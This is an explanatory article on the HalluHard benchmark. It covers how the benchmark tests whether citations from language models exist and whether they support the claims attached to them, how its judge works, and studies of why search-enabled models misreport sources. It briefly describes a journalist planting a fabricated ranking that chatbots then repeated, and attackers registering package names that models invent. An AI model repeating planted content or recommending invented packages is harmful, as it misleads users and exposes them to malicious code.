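# HalluHard's finding that web search yields real citations but often unsupported claims

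## What does it take for a cited claim to be grounded?

A large language model is a computer program, trained on an enormous amount of writing, that produces text one fragment at a time by choosing a likely continuation of the text so far. Products such as ChatGPT and Claude use these models to answer questions, and some of the answers contain statements that nothing supports, which researchers call hallucination. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, define it as producing false outputs or "answers that are not substantiated by evidence".

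Developers rely on two remedies, inline citations and web search. An inline citation names a source where a statement relies on it, so that a reader can look the statement up. With web search, the model sends a query, receives pages or extracts from them, and writes its answer with that material available. Without search, a model has to reconstruct its references from what it retained from training. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, note that early versions of ChatGPT commonly produced broken links and made-up titles and authors.

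A link to a real page can still mislead, because the page may not contain what the answer attributes to it. The HalluHard benchmark (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) checks separately whether the reference is sound and whether the source supports the claim. For questions about court cases, scientific research and medical guidelines, the researchers asked models for answers with inline citations, then checked a sample of the cited claims one by one. On the research questions, with web search on, the reference was faulty for 6.4% of claims from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in its thinking mode and 7.0% of claims from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The content check failed for 51.6% of GPT-5.2's claims and 29.5% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

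### The two tests

Both tests apply to an atomic claim, which is one checkable statement from a longer answer, together with its citation. A single answer can contain many such claims. Fan and colleagues found more than 120 in ten answers to research questions. An automatic judge built on a language model returns two verdicts for each claim.

*Reference grounding* means that the cited source exists and that the citation details given for it are correct. The judge's instructions for legal cases, which closely resemble those for research and medicine, require any names, year, volume or page the model supplied to match a real record exactly, so a real court decision cited with the wrong year fails.

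*Content grounding* means that the cited source fully supports the claim the model attributes to it. A claim is not grounded if the source contradicts it, doesn't address it, or supports it only partially. A paraphrase is grounded if it is clearly equivalent to the original and adds no detail or certainty.

A claim that fails either test counts as a hallucination.

### An example from the benchmark

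Fan and colleagues illustrate the difference with a claim about SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The claim was that SimpleQA gathers challenging fact-seeking questions that cover diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge", with a citation to "Wei et al., 2024", the paper that introduced the benchmark.

The reference is sound. The paper exists, its first author is Jason Wei, and it appeared in 2024. Another 2024 paper, on the factual accuracy of language models' long answers, also has a first author named Wei, but the claim includes the name SimpleQA, so it's clear which paper is being cited.

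Checking the content takes more care because the sentence makes several assertions. The paper supports most of them. The questions are challenging because their writers could keep a question only if at least one of four model answers to it was wrong. They are also fact-seeking and cover a wide range of topics, with 858 on science and technology, 709 on politics and 550 on art. The last assertion is wrong. One of Wei and colleagues' criteria for the questions was "Reference answers should not change over time". A writer could not ask who Meredith's partner is in the television series *Grey's Anatomy*, because a new season might change the answer; the question had to specify, say, Season 13. Adding "as of 2023" was not allowed either. A second person then answered every question independently, and the team removed those that this person judged not to be timeless. For fast-changing knowledge,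 the paper points to a different benchmark, FreshQA.

The verdict of a content failure seems right, because "time-sensitive" ordinarily describes knowledge that goes out of date, and the paper excludes such knowledge. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and many of the questions name a year, but this only makes the material related to time, not time-sensitive in the ordinary sense.

The error is also easy to miss. The rule about unchanging answers appears in the data collection section but not in the abstract, so someone who read only the abstract would find a real paper on the right subject that seemed to fit the claim.

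### Three possible outcomes

Two yes-or-no tests would seem to allow four results. For any claim that the judge is able to check, only three occur:

| Outcome | Reference grounding | Content grounding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real source, supported claim | Pass | Pass | SimpleQA consists of short, fact-seeking questions (cited to Wei et al., 2024) |
| Real source, unsupported claim | Pass | Fail | SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge (cited to Wei et al., 2024) |
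| No such source | Fail | Fail | Either statement, cited to a paper that nobody wrote |

Content grounding depends on whether the cited text supports the claim, so a claim whose cited source does not exist cannot have grounded content. This holds even if another paper supports the claim, because the model did not cite that paper. HalluHard's judge therefore records a content failure whenever the reference fails. As a result, the published content failure rates also include claims whose source failed.

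When a model cites a real source but gets a detail wrong, the claim fails both tests. A person given the correct title and the wrong year could usually find the intended work and read it, but the judge's instructions forbid it to repair the citation this way. The content goes unchecked because of a scoring rule, whereas for an invented paper no check is possible.

### Support, truth, reliance and source quality

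A claim can meet the definition of content grounding without being true. While checking their data, Wei and colleagues found that history.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. An answer could give either date, accurately cite the site that gives it and pass both of HalluHard's tests, although at most one of the dates is right. A true claim can also lack support from the document it cites. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model's answer correctly gives Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document that only praises the city's night-life.

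Fan and colleagues define hallucination purely in terms of grounding and treat stale training data and faulty reasoning as separate kinds of failure. So a hallucination rate of 30% does not mean that 30% of the claims are false. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* confuses ungrounded claims with false ones when it reports that the best model produced incorrect information in nearly a third of cases. Some of those claims may well be true but badly sourced, and the verdicts do not show how many.

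Reliance is harder to see. Suppose that a search returns a document stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the model gives that answer and cites the document. The model may have taken the answer from the document. It may equally have produced the answer from training and then attached the document because it matched, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The printed answer is identical in both cases. Their definition of a *faithful* citation accordingly has three conditions:

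1. The document is among those that the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document had a causal effect on the statement.

Content grounding requires that the cited source support the claim, but not that the model relied on that source to produce it. A model can also rely on a document and then cite it for something the document does not contain. An answer's citations may not list every source that could have informed it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a noticeable share of claims had support in pages that the search returned but the answer never cited.

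Fan and colleagues write in the HalluHard paper that when they can retrieve a source and verify the quoted passage, they treat this as evidence that the model is drawing on that document. This inference goes further than their method allows. A verified passage shows that the source exists and contains the right words, but it is weak evidence about where the answer came from. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) notes that a citation can be "correct and unfaithful at the same time". The two verdicts do not depend on the inference, so the failure rates are valid without it.

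A claim can be grounded and still rest on an unreliable source. Thomas Germain, a BBC reporter, put an article on his personal website about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs, including the results of a South Dakota contest that he had made up. He describes the stunt in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything*, both ChatGPT and Google's Gemini went on to present him as a talented hot dog eater. An answer that repeated his ranking and cited his page would be grounded in both senses, because the page exists and supports the claim. Neither test is designed to detect that the page is worthless as evidence.

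### Where the distinction comes from

People misreport their sources too, and medical publishing had terms for these errors long before language models. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* opens with a warning from Franz Ingelfinger, a former editor of *The New England Journal of Medicine*, that cited sources may be "misquoted, inapplicable, unreliable and occasionally even imaginary". HalluHard would class an imaginary source as a reference failure and a misquoted one as a content failure, but a claim that accurately reports an unreliable source may pass both checks.

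*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) traces the systematic counting of such errors to a 1985 study by De Lacey and co-workers, which separated errors of content from formal ones, such as a misspelled author name or a wrong page number. The field calls the formal errors citation errors and the content errors quotation errors, even when nothing is quoted word for word. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) still defines a quotation error as a reference that does not support the authors' claim.

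HalluHard applies nearly the same standard but counts errors differently. Jergas and Baethge removed a reference from the total when it was too garbled for anyone to trace the source. HalluHard keeps such a claim in the total and counts it as a content failure. The medical studies also mostly grade quotation errors as major or minor, while HalluHard uses a single verdict. Both differences affect any comparison of error rates between models and human authors.

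*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues at Google Research, 2021) gives the most careful early standard for machine-written text, called "Attributable to Identified Sources". A statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* that the system supplies with it if an ordinary hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The time matters because "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" has no definite meaning until the reader knows when it was written. Context is also needed to turn a reply like "he was 25 years old" into a full statement about a named person before anyone can test it. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave factual truth and source quality to other measures.

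Rashkin and colleagues' standard is more permissive than HalluHard's about claims the reader has to work out from the source. In their main example, the statement is that George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The passage gives only his date of birth, in February 1943, and the release date, in November 1968, so the reader has to subtract, but they still count the statement as attributable. HalluHard's judge is instructed not to infer details that the source does not state explicitly. Taken literally, that instruction could lead the judge to fail the same claim.

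Two papers from 2026 draw finer distinctions. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) checks whether the link works, whether the source is relevant and whether it supports the claim. Relevance and support were hard to separate. When six language models labelled the test data, they disagreed about relevance most often over sources that were on the right topic but factually wrong. In the paper's worked example, the claim describes a Taylor series (a way of writing a mathematical function as a sum of simpler terms) as a finite sum, while the cited source defines it as an infinite one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, checks first that a cited paper or clinical trial exists and then whether it supports the claim, with a separate grade for partial support. The sentence about SimpleQA, which is mostly right but wrong at the end, would probably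 get that middle grade, although HalluHard counts it as a failure.

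## How does HalluHard test models and judge their citations?

Web search has made some older tests of factual accuracy too easy. Fan and colleagues give the example of SimpleQA, where OpenAI's GPT-5, with thinking and web search on, answers 95.1% of the questions correctly. About 3% of the questions are probably faulty, so models have little room left to improve. HalluHard instead asks for long answers on specialised subjects, where finding a relevant page is not enough.

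The tested model cites its sources during a short conversation. An automatic extractor then picks out the cited claims, and the judge looks up the sources.

### The questions

HalluHard has 950 seed questions, each of which starts one conversation. Law, scientific research and medical guidelines have 250 questions each, and coding has 200. Experts in each field reviewed the questions.

Most of the legal questions come from *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of commercial AI tools for legal research. Fan and colleagues chose four of its question types because they invite open-ended answers:

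- well-established legal rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright
- questions that the US Supreme Court decided between 2000 and 2019
- points of law that a federal appeals court recently changed
- practice questions for the bar exam, without the multiple-choice options

A language model wrote 50 more questions based on past California bar exams, and a law student checked them. The other 200 of the 250 questions should then come from the earlier study, but that study's appendix lists only 80 questions of these four types. Fan and colleagues do not explain where the remaining 120 came from.

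GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers on arXiv, a server where scientists post their work, often before journal publication. Half of the papers are niche, with between 5 and 30 citations, and half are well known, with more than 1,000. Fan and colleagues chose papers from 2023 or earlier so that the tested models would have been trained on them. The earliest training cutoff they list for these models is May 2024, but a paper's date alone cannot show that it was in the training data.

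One of these questions is how survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event such as death, accounts for people for whom the event has not yet been observed. The question doesn't name the paper it was based on, and the model doesn't have to cite that paper. The judge checks whichever sources the model cites. "Niche" therefore describes where the question came from, and a model may well cite a famous textbook to answer a niche question.

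The medical questions are based on published guidelines, such as those of NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in England. Fan and colleagues converted the PDFs to text, kept guidelines that were public before 2023, and had GPT-5-mini write questions in the style of a written exam. One question covers the role of protein kinase inhibitors in cancer treatment, including how they work and what they typically target.

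The coding questions follow a template from *Importing Phantoms*, in which Krishna, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) measured how often models write code that relies on packages that do not exist. (A package is ready-made code that programmers install and reuse.) They combined seven opening phrases with thirteen tasks and filled in a programming language. One question that Fan and colleagues print uses one of the seven openings with a new task, asking for five Scala libraries that implement a certain networking protocol. HalluHard covers Python, Scala, R and Elixir.

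### The conversation

Each conversation has three turns. After each of the first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation so far and writes a follow-up question. For law, it is told to write a specific, non-repetitive question that a practitioner or student might naturally ask next. The tested model then receives the whole conversation and the new question.

In the sample conversation on Fan and colleagues' project website, the first question is what it means for a language model to hallucinate. The next is a request for a straightforward benchmark, and the model's answer includes the false claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The last question is about open-ended writing. The model's input now includes its earlier false claim, so an early mistake can affect later turns.

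Asking follow-up questions is closer to ordinary use than asking a single question, but it makes models slightly harder to compare. All models start from the same seed questions, but the follow-ups depend on their answers, so two models usually face different questions from the second turn onwards.

With every question, including follow-ups, Fan and colleagues instruct the model to cite its sources. They print the version used for legal questions, which requires an inline citation at the end of every sentence that relies on a legal authority or other outside source. It also requires "pinpoint cites", meaning the exact page or passage, and forbids listing references that aren't cited in the text. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that they require verbatim quotations from the sources, but the printed instruction doesn't include this requirement, and the answers in the sample conversation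 paraphrase.

### Which models could search the web

Only two entries in the main results had web search, GPT-5.2 in thinking mode and Claude Opus 4.5. Both models date from late 2025, and each used the search tool in its maker's API at the default settings. The other 15 entries had no search. Some of these are the same model with thinking on or off, meaning with or without working through a problem before answering.

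Google's Gemini 3 models could search the web through Google's Vertex AI Search, but the judge could not open the links it returned, so Fan and colleagues left out Gemini 3 with web search. They also tested the open-weight models DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The programming interfaces for these models had no built-in web search.

As a result, HalluHard's evidence about web search comes from two models, each with a different search tool. If one model makes fewer errors, the reason could be the model itself, its search tool or how the two work together.

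### From answers to claims

The extractor is also a language model. Fan and colleagues print only the law version of its instructions, as they do for the judge, and say the research and medical versions are similar.

The extractor looks for a statement and the source cited for it. It copies the passage word for word and records the name of the source and what the answer attributes to it. The citation may come at the end of the answer if something like a footnote number ties it to the statement. If the connection is unclear, the extractor must not guess. It also skips sources that the answer merely mentions and remarks in which the model expresses uncertainty.

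HalluHard therefore doesn't check statements without a citation. A model could invent a rule of law, cite nothing for it, and keep the same hallucination rate. The instruction to cite every such sentence discourages this, but the score doesn't penalize models for ignoring it. HalluHard's rates describe only the cited part of an answer, and the uncited part could have a higher or lower rate.

The claims are also less atomic than the name suggests. The extractor must give each source its own entry, but the statement attached to that source can have several parts. For instance, the SimpleQA sentence counts as one claim even though it makes several assertions, and each additional assertion gives the claim another way to fail.

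To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues use 100 of the 250 seed questions in each of the three citation domains and sample five claims at random from each answer. With three answers per conversation, the maximum for each model in each domain is

100 conversations × 3 answers × 5 claims = 1,500 claims.

The actual number is often lower because some answers contain fewer than five cited claims. For example, GPT-5.2 without thinking produced 1,267 claims on the legal questions.

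Sampling a fixed number keeps very long answers from dominating the result. Fan and colleagues also argue that it reduces the advantage of a model that looks accurate because it says little. I expect that effect to be limited.

A short answer with five safe claims scores better than a long answer with the same five plus fifteen riskier ones, and the long answer gets no credit for the extra information.

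### How the judge checks a claim

The judge runs on GPT-5-mini in thinking mode, together with software that searches the web and downloads documents. It handles each claim as follows:

1. A language model acting as planner writes a search query and sends it to Serper, a service that returns Google results. Each round brings back five candidate sources. The planner then either decides that the evidence is sufficient or refines the query and searches again, for at most five rounds.
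2. In each round, the system picks a few candidates to open in full, typically up to two web pages and one PDF.
3. The system cuts the downloaded text into blocks. An embedding model, which turns passages into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings, finds the blocks most relevant to the claim. The judge receives at most about 1,500 words of them.
4. The judge compares the claim with this evidence and gives separate verdicts on the reference and the content, each with a short explanation. It flags technical failures separately.
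5. If the judge cannot reach a decision, the system passes the claim to a language model with agentic web search, which chooses its own searches and pages.

The judge can draw on whole documents but normally decides from an extract of about three pages. That is enough when one passage can confirm or refute the claim and the embedding model finds it. The extract is a weaker basis for judging claims about a paper's overall argument or about something the paper never does.

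### How this differs from SAFE

Fan and colleagues designed their judge to improve on the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (SAFE), released in 2024 with LongFact, a benchmark for long answers. SAFE also splits an answer into separate facts, and it rewrites each one to make sense on its own. It then runs five Google searches per fact by default and checks whether the results support the fact.

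SAFE uses only what the search service returns and never opens the pages. *VERISCORE* (2024), a later method that uses the same service, works from each result's title, link and snippet, the short extract shown under the link.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, argue that snippets often lack context and can mislead the evaluator. Their method first checks a fact against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that page does not support it. On 786 facts from biographies, it agreed with human annotators 89.3% of the time, versus 84.5% for SAFE. Access to a full page may explain the gain, although the method also drops one of SAFE's filtering steps.

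In a physics example from Fan and colleagues, a model cited a 2016 review of leptoquarks, which are hypothetical particles, for a claim about how they could affect a rare particle decay. SAFE rejected the claim because the snippets showed only that the review was about leptoquarks in general. HalluHard's judge found the relevant discussion in the review and accepted the claim.

SAFE's fixed number of searches is also wasteful. *FIRE* (Xie, Xing and colleagues, 2024) describes a fact-checker that, after each search, either answers if its confidence is high enough or searches again. This fact-checker cut search costs by an average factor of 16.5 compared with earlier systems and performed slightly better. HalluHard's planner stops early in much the same way. However, FIRE may also answer from the model's own knowledge without searching, which would not work for citations because that knowledge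 can confirm a statement without showing whether a particular paper contains it. HalluHard's printed instructions therefore require a web search for every claim except a statement of uncertainty.

This difference arises because SAFE was built to check whether search results support a statement, whatever source the answer cites. SAFE would normally accept the correct answer about Berlin even though it cites a document on nightlife, whereas HalluHard's judge should reject it.

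### The scoring rules

The printed legal instructions lead to these results:

| What the judge finds | Reference | Content | Hallucination? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The citation is correct and the source supports the whole claim | Yes | Yes | No |
| The citation is correct but the source supports only part of the claim, or none of it | Yes | No | Yes |
| The source exists but a cited detail is wrong | No | No | Yes |
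| No matching source turns up, or the citation is too vague to identify one | No | No | Yes |
| The model says that it is unsure or would need to check | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |
| A technical problem keeps the judge from opening the source | Not applicable | Not applicable | No |

The judge seems to be as strict about citation details in research papers as in law. It rejected one reference because the model gave the article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The legal prompt requires exact page references, so a model that follows it closely has more chances to fail.

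Since every reference failure also counts as a content failure, the content failure rate and the overall hallucination rate should be identical. In the published research results, they differ by 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and Fan and colleagues do not say why.

The exemption for technical problems makes sense when a site blocks automated visitors, but it also covers "page not found" errors, which invented web addresses tend to produce. A dead link alone may therefore not count against the model, though the judge can still catch an invented paper by searching for its title.

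For the three citation domains, the hallucination rate *H* is

*H* = (hallucinated claims ÷ extracted and verifiable claims) × 100%.

Fan and colleagues report the average over all three turns unless they state otherwise. They do not specify whether "verifiable" excludes claims whose sources the judge could not open, which affects the hallucination rate. For example, if the judge receives 100 claims, finds 30 hallucinations and cannot open the sources for another 10, the rate is 33.3% with those 10 excluded from the total and 30% with them included.

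### Why coding works differently

Code rarely comes with citations, so there is usually no source to check a statement against. The judge looks for three kinds of invention instead:

- an instruction to install a package or version that does not exist, such as the made-up `pandas-pro`
- an attempt to import a package that does not exist, or something that a real package does not contain
- a call to a function that does not exist, or to a real function with an invented option

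Krishna and colleagues describe how an attacker could exploit invented packages by registering a name that models keep recommending and filling the package with malicious code. They detected invented packages by comparing names with the official package lists for each programming language. HalluHard instead uses GPT-5-mini with web search, which can also look for mistakes in how real packages are used.

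The judge has to see the whole response because a program often defines its own functions. A web search for one of those functions would find nothing, and a judge that saw only that line might wrongly call it an invention. The code that Fan and colleagues released therefore has a separate mode for coding. The formula is different too:

*H* = (hallucinated responses ÷ total responses) × 100%.

HalluHard scores all 200 coding conversations, which gives 600 responses per model. The judge stops checking a category once it finds an error there. A response fails if it has even one error of any of the three kinds, so a program with a single wrong option scores the same as one built entirely on invented packages.

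A rate per response is not comparable with a rate per claim. If a program has ten package names and function calls, each with an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the program has about a 26% chance of containing at least one error. HalluHard's overall averages, such as the 30.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, nevertheless give the per-response coding rate the same weight as each of the three per-claim rates. Only the three citation domains can show whether a model cited a real source that doesn't support its claim.

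## Why do models with web search still misreport the sources they cite?

Search results usually contain everything a model needs to write a correct reference. To report a source's content accurately, the model must also find the right passage, understand it and attach it to the right sentence. HalluHard compared models with search on and off but did not vary these steps, so any more specific cause proposed for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 is a hypothesis. Experiments on other systems have demonstrated several causes.

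### From query to citation

Take the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, cited to Wei et al., 2024, and suppose that a model with web search wrote it. Search tools differ, but the model would go through roughly these steps:

1. It decides whether to search. If it doesn't, both the claim and the reference come from memory.
2. It writes a query, such as "benchmark of short factual questions for language models".
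3. The search tool returns a list of results, typically with a title, a link and a snippet for each. One of them is the SimpleQA paper.
4. The model opens the link or moves on. The page for a paper usually shows the authors, the date and the abstract, while the full text is often in a separate PDF.
5. If the model has the full text, it looks for the relevant passage. Here that is the rule that answers should not change over time.
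6. It writes the sentence, drawing on this source, on other results and on what it retained from training.
7. It attaches the citation.

By the fourth step, the model has the title, authors, year and a working link. It can pass the reference check by copying them, unless it also adds a page number. But the abstract doesn't mention the rule, so nothing the model has seen so far contradicts the words "time-sensitive". A model that skips the fifth step can guess, and the guess is plausible because a test of factual knowledge could well include current events.

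In *MagTrace* (2026), an experiment on what the scientific literature reports about the magnetic order of materials, a single search produced almost nine-tenths of the gain in "citation integrity" that a full agent achieved. This score requires that a cited paper exist, be eligible and support the claim. It was 0.425 without search, 0.812 with one search and 0.867 for a full agent. Without search, the model usually cited papers by title alone, and for a quarter of the results that could be checked, none of the titles led to a paper in the databases.

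Search also improved the content in that experiment. Abstracts contradicted 17% of the citations written without search, but 5% of those written after one search. But this comparison checks citations only against abstracts, so it can't show whether the model correctly reported details from the body of a paper.

### How much of the source the model sees

Fan and colleagues attribute the high content failure rate on research questions partly to file formats. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from search result links. This would stop them at the fourth step. The paper includes no run in which the same models could open the files, so it does not measure how many errors the restriction caused.

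HalluHard's other results only partly fit this explanation. With search on, GPT-5.2's overall hallucination rate was 52.6% on research questions and 48.8% on medical guidelines, which are also often PDFs, but only 35.6% on legal cases. Of these three areas, Claude Opus 4.5 did worst on legal cases, at 33.0%, compared with 29.6% on research and 29.2% on medicine. If PDFs were the main obstacle for Claude, research and medicine should have been harder than law. The restriction applied to both models, so it alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 misreported research sources so much more often than Claude.

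Fan and colleagues write that the type of source "likely explains" that difference, since Claude cited far more encyclopedic pages and GPT more often retrieved research papers. This is reasonable, because an encyclopedia entry states the main facts outright, while a paper may spread a finding over a table, a caption and a paragraph of qualifications. If they are right, some of Claude's advantage comes from citing pages that are easier to report accurately, rather than from reading more carefully. The paper doesn't test this by comparing the two models on the same type of source.

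*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) provides direct evidence that the amount of source text a model sees matters. A small, four-billion-parameter model wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions, each taken from a real paper. Chaganti varied how much of each source the model saw, from 400 characters, about the length of a long snippet, to 1,500, about the length of an abstract. The sources came from the system's own search in one set of runs and were the papers cited in the original paper in the other.

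| Characters shown per source | Supported claims, sources found by search | Supported claims, sources the real authors cited |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

More text led to more supported claims in both sets, and a second automatic judge confirmed the increase. At 1,500 characters the two sets were level, so giving the model better papers did not make its claims about them more accurate. The experiment shows that giving this model too little of a source causes unsupported claims. There must be other causes too, because 42% of the claims were still unsupported when the model was given the most text. Even that was far less than a full paper, and a frontier model might respond differently.

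Longer extracts don't always help. Chaganti notes that in WebCiteS, a 2024 study, citation scores fell when models received full pages instead of curated snippets. A curator has already found the relevant passage, which is the fifth step in the list above, but a model given the full page has to do this itself. *CiteGuard* (2025) describes an agent for validating citations. When the agent read whole papers instead of looking up passages, it used twice as much text and its accuracy rose by only 3.07%. Looking up passages seems to be nearly as good, provided that the full text is available to search.

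Missing full text can also cause errors earlier, when the search engine ranks results. *Benchmarking Literature Retrieval for a Model Organism* (2026) tested searches for papers about the slime mould *Dictyostelium*, first using only abstracts and then adding passages from the full text. Where the abstract lacked the evidence for a claim, the added passages improved the results for 46.6% of queries and worsened them for 8.0%. A search engine that searches only abstracts may therefore miss the paper with the evidence and return another on the same topic.

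A model that reads only a paper's abstract could repeat it accurately and still overstate the finding. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model grade how strongly articles state their main result in different sections. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract and conclusions than in the discussion. Thelwall treats overstatement by models as a risk and did not measure it in their answers. It may explain few of HalluHard's failures, because the abstract is part of the source and a judge that sees it could accept the claim.

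### Combining several sources

Most answers draw on more than one page. Deep research systems, which run many searches and write long cited reports, can show what happens when a model merges sources, because they pass text through a chain of separate agents. A searcher extracts or summarizes web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared each agent's output with the material it had received, using three open-source systems and 20 report requests.

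Errors were rare when an agent handled one document at a time. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8% of extracted snippets were faulty, compared with 62.0% of the sentences summarizing everything a query had returned and 70.8% of the sentences in the researcher's notes. These figures are not quite comparable, because a snippet could fail only by losing necessary context, while a sentence could also fail because a citation was missing or incomplete.

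The contrast is clearer in a second system, MS-Agent. Its searcher ran on GPT-5 nano, the weakest model in the system, and made mistakes in only 0.9% of its single-document summaries. Its reporter, which writes the chapters, ran on the stronger GPT-5 mini and made mistakes in 61.6% of its sentences. In 78% of those mistakes, the reporter's material did not fully support something in the sentence. Evidently, even a stronger model can make mistakes when it writes from many notes, though a weak one can summarize a single document well.

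Errors in the finished reports came most often from the last agent in the chain. For AI-Q, Hirsch and colleagues traced 84.7% of them to this agent, the orchestrator. Fewer than a third of the orchestrator's errors were unsupported statements. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the sources for a sentence. HalluHard would not detect the mistakes that left a sentence without any citation. The third system, TrajectoryKit, ran on a small model throughout, and its orchestrator instead repeatedly made up precise statistics and cited sources that did not contain them.

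To test their diagnosis, Hirsch and colleagues gave AI-Q's orchestrator the original snippets in place of the researcher's notes. Across 50 requests, the share of sentences with adequate citations rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. Both figures have a standard error of about four percentage points, so the gain could be partly due to chance. A separate measure, of whether the citations given were appropriate, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%.

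These results are good evidence that errors enter when a system rewrites and merges its material. However, the results come from chains of agents that differed in both model and task. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also have to merge search results into one answer, so they could plausibly have the same weakness.

### Citations that match the topic but not the claim

The final step can fail even when the sentence is true. For example, a model can attach a document to an answer it already had, which is called post-rationalization. Some systems are designed to write the answer first and search for sources afterwards. Wallat and colleagues tested Cohere's Command R+, a model trained to answer from supplied documents. The model first predicts which documents are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and finally writes a version with them.

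The researchers used real questions and gave the model five Wikipedia passages for each. They then took short phrases that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", appended the bare phrase to a different document and asked the question again. The phrase alone is no evidence that the emperor penguin is the largest penguin, so it should not attract a citation. The model often cited the altered document all the same:

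- in 12% of cases when the document was a random one
- in 57% when the document was relevant but the model had not cited it before
- in 55% when the model had previously cited the document for something else

The experiment shows that a matching phrase can trigger a citation in this model, but not how often this happens in normal use. The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized, but that figure applies only to documents that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. Some of the relevant documents may already have supported the statement. Wallat and colleagues note that they tested only one model and assumed that the extra text did not change how the model arrived at its answer.

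van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, as it answered simple factual questions. They used activation patching, a method that copies internal values from one run of a model into another to find out which parts change the output. They identified a group of components behind the choice to add a citation, and this choice relied heavily on shallow cues, such as whether the document mentions the same person or thing as the answer. A model that cites this way would often find the right topic and the wrong evidence. The SimpleQA paper mentions SimpleQA throughout, so it could attract a citation for almost any statement about the benchmark, true or false.

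Newer models also seem to give too much weight to resemblance. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tests whether models recognize how far a research proposal differs from published work. The researchers built each question from a published paper. When that paper differed from the proposal in several core parts, the models still labeled it a near match 48% of the time, compared with 6% for other papers that differed as much.

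The models caught most of these mistakes when they checked each paper separately, using the full text where it was available. They rejected 120 of 138 wrong claims and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. This suggests that many of the errors occur because the models don't check each paper carefully while writing. However, the separate check may also have given them text they lacked the first time, so the result doesn't show how much focusing on one paper helped by itself.

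*OpenBioRQ* similarly attributes wrong citations in answers to biomedical questions to a failure to link claims to the right sources, rather than to poor reasoning, because it found no association between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. As the paper acknowledges, an association may still exist.

Linking claims to their sources may be harder in longer answers. Dassen et al. (2026), in *FACTUM*, describe "attribution drift", in which information about where each fact came from fades as the model writes more. HalluHard's answers are long enough for this to matter, but the published results don't compare early and late claims within an answer, so they can't show whether drift occurs.

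### Misleading search results

Sometimes the search returns poor material. For *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 254 questions for which web searches bring up conflicting or unhelpful pages, and revised each one until several models repeatedly failed it. DeepSeek-R1 answered 22.4% correctly without search results, but 11.0% when the researchers inserted Google results into its prompt. The drop was similar whether the pages contradicted each other or lacked the answer.

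Better use of search can more than make up for noisy results. On the same questions, GPT-5 at high reasoning effort rose from 37.8% without search to 63.8% with ChatGPT's built-in search. But GPT-5 used this tool while DeepSeek was given inserted results, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model.

In another experiment, Pham and colleagues gave each model only documents that contained or implied the right answer, with no misleading pages. GPT-4.1 still answered only 48.0% of the questions correctly, and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. Having the right document is not enough when the question requires several steps of reasoning. The experiment did not include GPT-5, and newer models may extract answers more reliably. The questions are hard for people too. Five researchers, given the correct page and four misleading ones for each question, averaged 50.4% on a sample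 of 50.

SealQA shows that noisy search results affect the accuracy of answers, but it doesn't measure whether sources support those answers. A model can report a misleading page accurately, so noisy results would produce unsupported claims only indirectly, for example if the model combined two conflicting pages in one sentence and cited only one of them.

### Facts the model half remembers

A model that has not found the passage it needs may fall back on memory. Fan and colleagues suggest that models remember references better than content. Paper titles appear all over the web, whereas the details of a paper mostly appear only in its full text, so training data repeats the titles far more often. They offer this as a hypothesis for why content failures outnumber reference failures in every setting, with or without search. They see possible support in the coding results, where models made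 the fewest errors in Python, the best-documented of the four languages tested, but the languages differ in other ways too.

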